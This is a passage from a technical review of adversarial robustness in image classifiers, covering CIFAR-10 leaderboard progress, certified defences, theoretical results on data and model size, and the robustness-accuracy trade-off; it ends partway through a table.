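Some versions of adversarial training need less computation but produce less robust networks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports robust accuracies of 43.48% and 44.39% for two of them on an 18-layer network, compared with 46.95% for ten-step training. Robustness to larger perturbations is much harder to achieve, however much computation is used. With ten-step training, the same kind of network had a robust accuracy of 33.30% at a perturbation budget of 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255, and 11.48% at 32/255, which is barely above chance.

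### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The entries below come from RobustBench and are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except the second row, which uses 0.031. The numbers in a network's name are its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic design.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network | Additional training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | 87.14% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
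| 2019 | 53.08% | 84.92% | WideResNet-34-10 | None (TRADES loss) |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | WideResNet-28-10 | Photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs |
| 2021 | 66.10% | 88.74% | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
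| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

New entries often combined several changes, but some pairs of entries show the effect of one. In 2020, one group's 70-layer network reached 57.14% without extra photographs and 65.87% with them, a gain of 8.7 points. The same group's much smaller network (WideResNet-28-10) reached 62.76% with the extra photographs, so the larger size added about three points. Between 2021 and 2023, the 70-layer network gained 4.6 points with half as many synthetic pictures, mainly because a better generator made them. An 18-layer network with 100 million synthetic pictures reaches 58.50%, slightly more than the 70-layer network without any extra pictures.

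The best entry that lists no additional pictures, real or synthetic, reaches 58.09%. Better training methods and larger networks therefore account for about 14 of the 30 points gained since 2017. The other 16 came with additional pictures and networks large enough to make use of them. Synthetic pictures help surprisingly much, given that the generators were themselves trained on CIFAR-10 and RobustBench doesn't count their output as extra data. But the generators can produce a practically unlimited number of new pictures, so a network can't rely on memorising 50,000 of them.

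The 2024 entry still led the table in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. The closest competing entry adds a filter to the same trained network. This version scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have been a record, but only 73.10% against an attack that approximated the filter's gradient, lower than the network's score without the filter.

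Robustness at this level lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 points on CIFAR-10 between robust networks and ordinary ones of the same architecture. Robust accuracy is also much lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, at the same perturbation budget, the RobustBench leader reaches 42.66%, with a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

In *Characterising Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodriguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) compared adversarial training on ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, with a method that penalises large input gradients on unaltered pictures and needs no attack during training. They report robust accuracy of 56% for what they took to be the best adversarial training at the time and 52% for their own method, which used 60% of the computation. Comparing 56% with the 73.71% on CIFAR-10 doesn't show which problem is closer to a solution, because ImageNet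 has a hundred times as many classes, but the attacker may change each pixel value only half as much.

### Perturbations of a kind not used in training

The min-max problem specifies one set of allowed perturbations, and training gives no reason to expect robustness outside that set. For example, the usual L2 budget allows a large change to a single pixel value, but a network trained with an L∞ budget of 8/255 is not trained on such changes.

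Schott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, found that a digit classifier Mądry and colleagues had trained for the L-infinity norm was highly susceptible to L2 perturbations. Mądry and colleagues had earlier reported that it kept good accuracy under L2 perturbations of up to 4.5, which were large enough to confuse a person. Their attack had missed perturbations that Schott and colleagues found by trying a wider range of attacks, some of which did not use gradients. Even in the L-infinity norm, the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply once perturbations slightly exceeded the 0.3 budget used in training.

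More recent networks are also weaker against an attacker who can choose the norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across several norms for ten CIFAR-10 models. That figure needs confirmation because the paper's copy of the leaderboard gives one model 64.58%, while RobustBench lists it at 60.73%.

The design of a network affects how well its robustness carries over to other kinds of attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) changed the first stage of two modern architectures, replacing the step that cuts the image into square patches with several small convolutions. Robustness improved in the L-infinity norm used for training, and improved even more against L1 and L2 attacks, which were not used in training. (The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all changes.) However, nobody has a design that makes the choice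 of training perturbations unimportant.

### Proofs of robustness

All the robust accuracies above are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. Certified robustness means there is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the classifier's answer for a given input. The share of test pictures that are labeled correctly and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius.

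One way to prove that a classifier is robust on a given image is to compute the range of values each unit can take. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, and an attacker can change a and b by up to 0.1 each. The result can change by at most 0.3. Repeating this calculation through every layer gives a range for each class score. If the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the label. However, the ranges grow wider than necessary because the calculation treats each unit as if an attacker could push it to its extreme independently of the others, although all of them depend on the same image. For an ordinary deep network, the final ranges are too wide to prove anything, so designers have to train the network to keep them narrow.

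RobustBench includes one CIFAR-10 network of this type, a five-layer model from 2020. Its proven robust accuracy at 8/255 is 32.24%, nearly the same as its 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) raised the certified figure to about 40% with networks built to limit how fast any output can change. This is still some 33 points below the empirical record of 73.71%. Part of the gap is surely due to real fragility in the certified networks, because the constraints that make a proof possible also make the classifier worse. It is unknown how much of the 73.71% would survive a perfect attack.

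Randomised smoothing gets proofs for networks of any size by treating the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the exact guarantee. Take any classifier f, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the picture, and ask for f's label. Repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that f gives most often. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

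R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The proof uses the overlap of two bell curves. If an attacker shifts the picture by δ, the noisy versions come from a curve with a shifted centre, but most of them could just as well have come from the original picture. The drop in p_A is greatest when f's boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to δ. Even then, p_A falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and p_B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.5 changes the two probabilities from 90% and 10% to 61% and 39% at worst, and a shift of 0.64 can make them equal.

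Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label. More noise would raise this limit, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 picture typically has an L2 length of 28, over forty times the radius in the example.

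These guarantees are also much weaker in the L-infinity norm. An L2 radius of 0.64 covers every change of up to 2.9 brightness steps per value on a CIFAR-10 picture, well short of eight. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the limit is less than half a step.

Most later progress has come from classifying noisy images more accurately. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at an L2 radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached 71% by using a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to clean each noisy copy before a strong ordinary classifier labelled it. This figure is not directly comparable with the 56% for adversarial training on ImageNet, which was measured against changes of 4/255. Those changes can have an L2 length of about 6.1, twelve times the certified radius. CIFAR-10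 allows a fair comparison because both approaches have been tested there with the same norm and radius. At 0.5, the diffusion method certified about 65% of images, while the best adversarially trained networks classify about 85% correctly under AutoAttack.

### How many examples robust learning needs

The gains from additional images agree with a theoretical result that predates most of them. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples are needed for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy when two classes are normally distributed around opposite centres in d dimensions.

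Suppose d = 3,072, each entry of a class's centre is +1 or −1, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 3, and an attacker can move each entry by 0.5. The simplest learner uses a single example as its weight vector. A new example from the same class scores 3,072 on average, with a spread of around 550, so nearly all answers are right. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 2.5. An attacker who moves every entry against its weight lowers the score by 0.5 × 2.5 × 3,072, or nearly 3,900, and most answers become wrong. If the learner averages nine examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks to a third and their average size falls to about 1.17. The attack now lowers the score by about 1,800, leaving an average of nearly 1,300, and nearly all answers stay right.

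In this case, one example was enough for clean accuracy and a handful were enough for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the ratio between the two grows with the dimension d. They let the noise grow with the fourth root of d, which is about the most noise at which one example is still enough for clean accuracy. Robust learning then needs on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning algorithm.

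The result depends on the data distribution. For another model, in which every entry is +1 or −1, as in a digit with purely black and white pixels, Schmidt and colleagues found that rounding each entry before classifying removes the need for extra training examples, because rounding removes small perturbations. Pixels in photographs aren't limited to two values, but photographs don't follow a normal distribution around one centre per class either, so the theorem doesn't establish how many photographs would be enough. The evidence that more are needed comes from the leaderboard.

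### When a robust classifier is hard to find

Training a robust classifier may take an impractical amount of computation even when there is enough data. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed classification tasks in which a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust classifier. An efficient algorithm can learn an accurate but non-robust classifier for these tasks. However, finding a robust one takes exponentially many steps for a broad class of algorithms that learn from averages over the data, each correct up to a small error. Gradient descent on large batches fits this description quite well, since a gradient is an average over examples.

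The construction hides the robust pattern in one direction of a high-dimensional space, where the classes differ only in subtle ways that simple averages don't reveal. This is an existence proof using tasks designed to be hard. It is weak evidence about CIFAR-10, whose photographs weren't designed to be hard and on which adversarial training does make progress. But the theorem does show that even if people's ability to recognise perturbed pictures means a robust classifier exists, enough data and a sensible training method won't necessarily find it.

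### How many parameters smooth fitting needs

Mądry and colleagues had seen that robust networks need to be larger than ordinary ones. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a formula for the size. Scale the pictures to a length of about one, and let L be the fastest rate at which the classifier's output can change as the picture moves. If a model with p parameters fits n noisily labelled examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise would justify, then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

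L ≥ √(nd/p)

The argument starts with a single smooth function, chosen before anyone sees the data. In high dimensions, such a function has nearly the same value on nearly all pictures, for the same reason that most of a sphere lies close to its equator. The chance that it departs from this value by a fixed amount on a given picture is about exp(−d/L²). To fit the noise in the labels, it must depart from this value on a large share of the n pictures, which has a chance of about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p adjustable parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least nd/L², which matches the formula.

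CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures (n), each with 3,072 input values (d). A model with 50,000 parameters can fit the labels, but only with an L of at least about 55. To bring L down to about one, the model needs n times d parameters, or about 154 million. On this account, smoothness requires the very large networks of modern practice, which have far more parameters than training pictures.

The formula assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the model fits it. It also assumes that the distribution of pictures is spread out enough for smooth functions to be nearly constant, a property that the concentration bounds also needed and that photographs may lack. The parameters must have moderate sizes and a moderate influence on the output, since otherwise a single number with endless digits could encode the whole training set. Finally, the formula bounds the steepest slope anywhere,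 while robust accuracy depends on the slope near test pictures.

Actual networks do not show a threshold at n times d. For MNIST, the product is 47 million, but the digit classifier that withstood changes of 0.3 had only about 3.3 million parameters. This may be because digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, which makes their effective dimension smaller. Using an effective dimension also makes the CIFAR-10 figure very uncertain. If d were 20, close to one estimate of the dimension of a class of photographs, the product would be one million. If n should instead include the 300 million synthetic pictures used to train the current record network, the product would be nearly a trillion, thousands of times the number of parameters in that network. The record network doesn't contradict the law, because it falls well short of fitting every perturbed picture.

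The law sets a minimum network size for smooth fitting, but it doesn't guarantee that a larger network will be smooth. Large networks trained in the ordinary way still have robust accuracies of zero.

### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues approached the same requirements by measurement. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures from seven generator settings, over 200 runs in all. To measure the quality of the pictures, they used the FID, a distance between the statistics of synthetic and real pictures that is zero for a perfect match. Their best generator had an FID of 1.65 and their worst 35.54. They then fitted formulas such as

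loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the data grow, and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. B and E depend on the FID, so better pictures lower both E and the number of pictures needed to approach it.

According to the fits, when the synthetic pictures are good, the network and the data set should grow at about the same rate as the computing budget rises. By that standard, the earlier record holder was too large for its budget and was trained on too few pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and it reached 71.59%, almost a point above the earlier record. The larger run that produced the 73.71% result used 500 million training samples from 300 million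 distinct pictures and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Another network, trained only on synthetic pictures, reached 71.7%, also above the earlier record.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with perfect synthetic pictures and unlimited computation. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion in computation, and to a picture quality that no generator had reached. Two versions of the formula also give different values for the remaining loss (0.48 and 0.52), which must then be converted into accuracy. The prediction that gains will be slow and require much more computation therefore deserves more trust than the exact figure of 90%. Both predictions apply only to training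 methods and architectures like those used to fit the formulas, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge when they call for better ones.

The research team examined the test pictures to explain why the ceiling was below 100%. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 pictures. Three team members and GPT-4, then a leading language model that could also read images, labelled the altered versions of those pictures and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the originals. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the altered pictures, and each person's fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the altered pictures correctly.

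Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. They no longer showed the original class, so they do not count as adversarial examples. In 39% of these, the attack had produced something like a clear picture of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The others showed no recognisable object. Fort had already complained about invalid pictures of this kind, based on two examples.

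Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Assuming people would label the remaining 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy is 90.46% on the full set and 96.46% on the valid pictures. The first figure is very close to the predicted ceiling, which Bartoldson and colleagues take as support for both figures.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The three people knew what the study was about, and they never saw the 7,371 pictures they are assumed to have labelled correctly. Some of the 727 may have been doubtful even before the attack, because the pictures that a strong network gets wrong are often small, dark or cropped. The corrected score of 79.49% also favours the network, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid pictures to remove only among its failures. They kept every success, including any on a picture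 that the attack had made unrecognisable. The perturbations were also computed against a network, so the human scores do not represent how people would do against an attack on themselves, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

Despite these objections, the budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the true label, so nobody should expect a score of 100%. But changed labels do not explain all of the errors that current networks make. Even by the generous rule, 1,902 of the altered pictures that fooled the best current network still showed their original class.

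Other evidence on the scaling laws is limited but consistent with slow gains. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) fitted their own scaling laws at about the same time and reached the conclusion in their title, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. The CIFAR-10 record has not moved since 2024. The formulas would predict this for anyone without far more computation, but it might also mean that few groups have wanted to use 10²¹ operations on 32-by-32-pixel images.

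## The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually mislabel more unaltered pictures than ordinary networks do, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Some have proved that for certain tasks no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Others argue that a classifier can be both when recognising photographs, and they attribute the loss to too little training data, classifiers that are too simple, or the definition of robustness.

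### A task that forces a choice

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, in which every input is a list of d + 1 numbers:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = ηy plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1

The first number is a strong feature. If p = 0.95, its sign matches the class 95% of the time. The others are weak. If η = 0.03, each one's sign matches the class only 51.2% of the time.

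The average of the weak features is very informative, because their independent noise mostly cancels out. With d = 10,000, the average is centred on 0.03y and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when noise shifts it more than three standard deviations towards the wrong class, so a classifier that uses only the average is right 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change each number by up to 2η = 0.06 can move every weak feature by that amount against the true class. This moves their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the same classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The change is tiny compared with the noise in any single feature, but it gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have in the other class, so no way of processing them can reveal the attack.

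Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this task any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ/(1 − p)

whenever the budget is 2η or more. With p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, the limit is 0.95 × 0.01/0.05 = 19%.

The reason is that the strong feature and the weak features sometimes indicate different classes. Without an attack, these conflicts make up 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right in all of them. A classifier that errs on only 1% of inputs can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts. Under attack, conflicts make up 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right in all of them. These conflicts are indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the classifier still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs.

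At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both measures. Going from 95% to 99% clean accuracy therefore lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points. More data or a larger network cannot prevent this loss, because the theorem covers every classifier.

The choice between robustness and accuracy depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker may change each number by only 0.003, a tenth of η, the average of the weak features still gives the right class 99.7% of the time. The theorem would apply to photographs only if the patterns that a network needs for its last few points of clean accuracy were weaker than the budget and no robust pattern could carry the same information. Experiments with non-robust features suggest that networks use such fragile patterns. The main dispute is whether robust patterns could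 replace them.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that hardly predict the digit, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. They also got a robust classifier from ordinary training by restricting it to the more predictive pixels. As they allowed more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

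One objection to the trade-off is that people recognise photographs both accurately and robustly, so a classifier can have both properties. Tsipras and colleagues answered that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. On this view, a robust network loses the extra accuracy that those patterns provided.

Comparisons between ordinary networks also seemed to show a trade-off at the time. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller perturbations fooled the more accurate ones. One of its fitted curves gives the L-infinity distance as 0.085 + 0.043 · ln(1 − accuracy), which falls from 0.046 at 60% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. The curve cannot hold in general, because it reaches zero at an accuracy of about 86%, and ImageNet classifiers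 have since reached 91%.

### How TRADES weighs two kinds of error

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) treated the trade-off as something to adjust during training. They split robust error, the complement of robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. The ordinary WideResNet on RobustBench has a natural error of 5.22% and a boundary error of about 94.78%. The record holder has a natural error of 6.32% and a boundary error of 19.97%.

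A classifier could in principle reduce both errors to zero, so the split doesn't imply a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues therefore added an example in which it can't. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the class alternates from one interval of width ε to the next. The most accurate classifier follows these intervals and makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a higher natural error, 50%, but a lower robust error, also 50%.

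Their training method, TRADES, replaces each error with a loss that gradient descent can reduce:

minimise E[L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture x. The second compares the network's output for x with its output for x′, the worst perturbed version the attack can find, and pushes the boundary away from the training pictures. This term doesn't use the correct label y, so a network can also learn from unlabelled pictures. Mądry and colleagues instead compare the output for x′ with the correct label and have no separate term for x.

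The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts. As it approaches zero, training favours the most accurate classifier, and as it grows very large, training favours one whose answer never changes. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
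| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered the network's clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised its robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16% over the whole range of weights, while robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%.

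This table shows the trade-off for one network, data set and training method, and a better method can improve both clean and robust accuracy. On the 34-layer network that Mądry and colleagues used, TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for their method under the same attack. The earlier network therefore had not reached any limit set by the data.

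### How far apart the classes lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether classes of real pictures touch each other, as the strips do. For each test picture in CIFAR-10, they found the closest training picture with a different label, measured in the L-infinity norm. The smallest of these distances was 0.220, or 56 brightness steps. An attacker with the usual budget can move each picture by eight steps, which leaves the two far apart. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, had the smallest separation of the four data sets they examined. After they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples, its closest training pictures with different labels were 0.094 apart, three times the budget.

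Yang and colleagues proved that separation of this kind makes a perfect classifier possible. Suppose that any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, and let the classifier choose the class that contains the picture closest to its input. If an attacker moves a cat picture by less than r, it stays within r of the original and more than r from every picture in another class, so the classifier still answers "cat". For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27 steps, over three times the budget. Tsipras and colleagues' task doesn't meet the condition because its normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so the two classes overlap.

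The theorem depends on the distance between whole classes, including every picture anyone might take, but Yang and colleagues could measure only the distances between pictures in the data sets. They acknowledged this and argued that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

Separation within a data set is weak evidence, however, because two photographs of different scenes nearly always differ by more than 54 steps in at least one of their 3,072 values. If someone labelled the pictures in CIFAR-10 at random, the classes would still be well separated unless some pictures were near-duplicates, and the same construction would produce a robust classifier for those meaningless labels. The measurement therefore shows that the pictures in the data sets aren't too close together for robust classification, but it can't show that a network could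 learn a robust rule that works on new pictures.

Yang and colleagues' training experiments are more informative on that point. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy on the training and test pictures separately, using ten steps of PGD for the attack:

| Pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 99.84% | 93.45% |
| Test | 83.51% | 43.51% |

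The network was both accurate and robust on its training pictures, so it had enough capacity to combine the two there. Both its accuracy and its robustness fell on new pictures. An ordinary network's clean accuracy fell much less, from 100% on training pictures to 93.81% on test pictures.

If poor generalisation causes the loss, a method that helps networks generalise should improve both clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one unit. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. The best ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 96.66%, so dropout recovered about half of the loss. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and robust accuracy fell slightly with plain adversarial training,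 from 43.51% to 43.07%.

### Correct examples that mislead

Adversarial training can make a network generalise worse, even though the perturbed pictures have correct labels and extra correct examples ought to help. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that this can happen even when the true rule is simple, noiseless and robust.

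A small example of their argument has three inputs and a true output that always equals the first input. The learner predicts a weighted sum of the inputs, using the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean length that fits its examples. Its only example is the input (0, 0, 1) with output 0, so it sets all the weights to zero. If the first input has a variance of 1 in new data, the learner's average squared error is 1.

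If we add a second, correct example with input (1, 1, 0) and output 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 0). The new example requires the first two weights to sum to one, but the learner divides that sum equally and so gives the second input an influence it shouldn't have. If the second input has a variance of 10, the average squared error rises to (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75. A third example, (0, 1, 0) with output 0, would fix all three weights at their true values and remove the error.

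Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the harm comes from a mismatch between the learner's bias toward small weights and the way the inputs vary. If all inputs vary equally and independently, or if the examples cover every direction, extra correct examples never increase the error. A perturbed training picture is an extra correct example. It forces the network to fit the area around one picture, which may make its answers worse for pictures far from any in the training set.

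Their remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary network labels many unlabelled pictures, and a second network trains adversarially on both these and the original ones. The second network learns robustness near the training pictures while staying close to the ordinary network's answers elsewhere. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the method removes the trade-off completely for noiseless linear problems. In their earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), it removed most of the trade-off in an artificial problem whose true function is a staircase. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of training set they tried. But Yang and colleagues found that it doesn't fully close the gap in clean accuracy with an ordinary network, particularly without unlabelled pictures.

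Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows, which suggests that it might vanish with unlimited data. By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training images and reduced it with many. They saw the initial benefit mostly on handwritten digits, and much less on CIFAR-10, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to. The loss of accuracy could also grow at first and then shrink as the training set grows. Neither experiment used images beyond the standard training sets, so any conclusion about unlimited data is an extrapolation.

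### What the definition demands

The usual definition of robust accuracy requires a classifier to give the original label for every perturbation within the budget. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argued that this requirement creates part of the trade-off. Suppose that 60% of people call a blurred picture a cat and the rest call it a dog, and that a small perturbation reverses these shares. No model could do better than one that predicted the shares exactly for both pictures. The usual robust loss would still penalise that model, because it compares the prediction for the perturbed picture with the label of the original, so training pulls the network away from the true probabilities.

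Pang and colleagues proposed a different measure, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE). It also uses the worst perturbed picture, but it compares the model's probabilities with that picture's true probabilities. A model that reproduces the true probabilities everywhere therefore has the lowest possible error. Nobody knows the true probabilities for a perturbed picture, so training has to approximate them.

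Other definitions of robustness have other drawbacks. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) distinguishes a classifier that is correct throughout the neighbourhood of an image from one that is correct on the image itself and gives the same answer for nearby images. An even weaker definition requires only that the answer stay the same, whether or not it is right. A classifier that labels every image "frog" meets this definition perfectly, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%.

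This argument matters in practice only if changes within the budget alter the true label often enough. Bartoldson and colleagues found that about 280 of the 10,000 test pictures clearly looked like another class after the attack. A network that agreed with people on those pictures would lose about 2.8 points of robust accuracy under the usual definition.

A network that keeps outdated labels on altered pictures could still label every unaltered picture correctly, so it wouldn't have to lose any clean accuracy. Changed labels explain lost clean accuracy only if training a network to keep outdated labels also makes it less accurate on unaltered pictures. Pang and colleagues hold that it does and call this one of the essential reasons for the trade-off.

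### Small budgets and flexible classifiers

The newest theoretical result concerns classifiers that can draw a boundary of any shape. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider two classes with known distributions. The Bayes classifier, which gives the more probable class at every point, has the highest possible clean accuracy. Another classifier has the highest possible robust accuracy at budget ε. Morris and colleagues bound the distance between the regions that the two assign to a class, meaning the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. They call this distance geometric accuracy. It is at most

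C√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and Cε if it is smooth

where C doesn't depend on ε. Two of the three had earlier proved a bound proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), which is useless in many dimensions. With ε = 8/255 and d = 3,072, that power of ε is 0.999, whereas √ε is 0.18.

Moving the decision boundary slightly away from the Bayes boundary reduces clean accuracy very little, because the two classes are almost equally probable there. If the boundary moves by a distance t, the extra error is roughly proportional to t², since both the width of the affected strip and the average difference between the class probabilities in it grow with t. For a smooth boundary, the loss of clean accuracy should therefore shrink about as fast as ε².

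This result does not contradict that of Tsipras and colleagues. Morris and colleagues describe the earlier example as a limit on linear classifiers, but the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so flexibility alone can't explain the difference. The two results concern different perturbation budgets. Morris and colleagues fix the distributions and describe what happens as ε approaches zero, while Tsipras and colleagues set ε to at least 2η, which is just large enough to reverse every weak feature. Limited flexibility does matter in a task that Nakkiran analysed, where linear classifiers can't be both accurate and robust. He concluded that robustness conflicts with simplicity rather than with accuracy.

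The new bound is hard to apply to photographs. In the smooth case, C grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, d. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, dε is about 96, while no two photographs are more than 1 apart in the L-infinity norm, so the bound is informative only if the remaining constant is very small. The version for a finite training set requires on the order of 1/ε^(kd) examples, with k between 1.5 and 3, and even at k = 1.5 that number has nearly 7,000 digits.

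Morris and colleagues assume that at least one class has some probability at every point and that the balance between the classes shifts steadily across the boundary, whereas Yang and colleagues assume an empty gap between the classes. Both results are evidence against a necessary trade-off, but no distribution can satisfy both sets of assumptions.

### The loss in current models

Bunzel's VanillaBench, published in July 2026, measures how much clean accuracy defended models actually lose. It takes all 186 models from four RobustBench leaderboards and subtracts from each model's clean accuracy that of an ordinary classifier. Bunzel used several ordinary classifiers for comparison, including one of the same or a closely related architecture and the best one on record:

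| Leaderboard | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss against matched architecture | Mean loss against best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points | 7.71 points |
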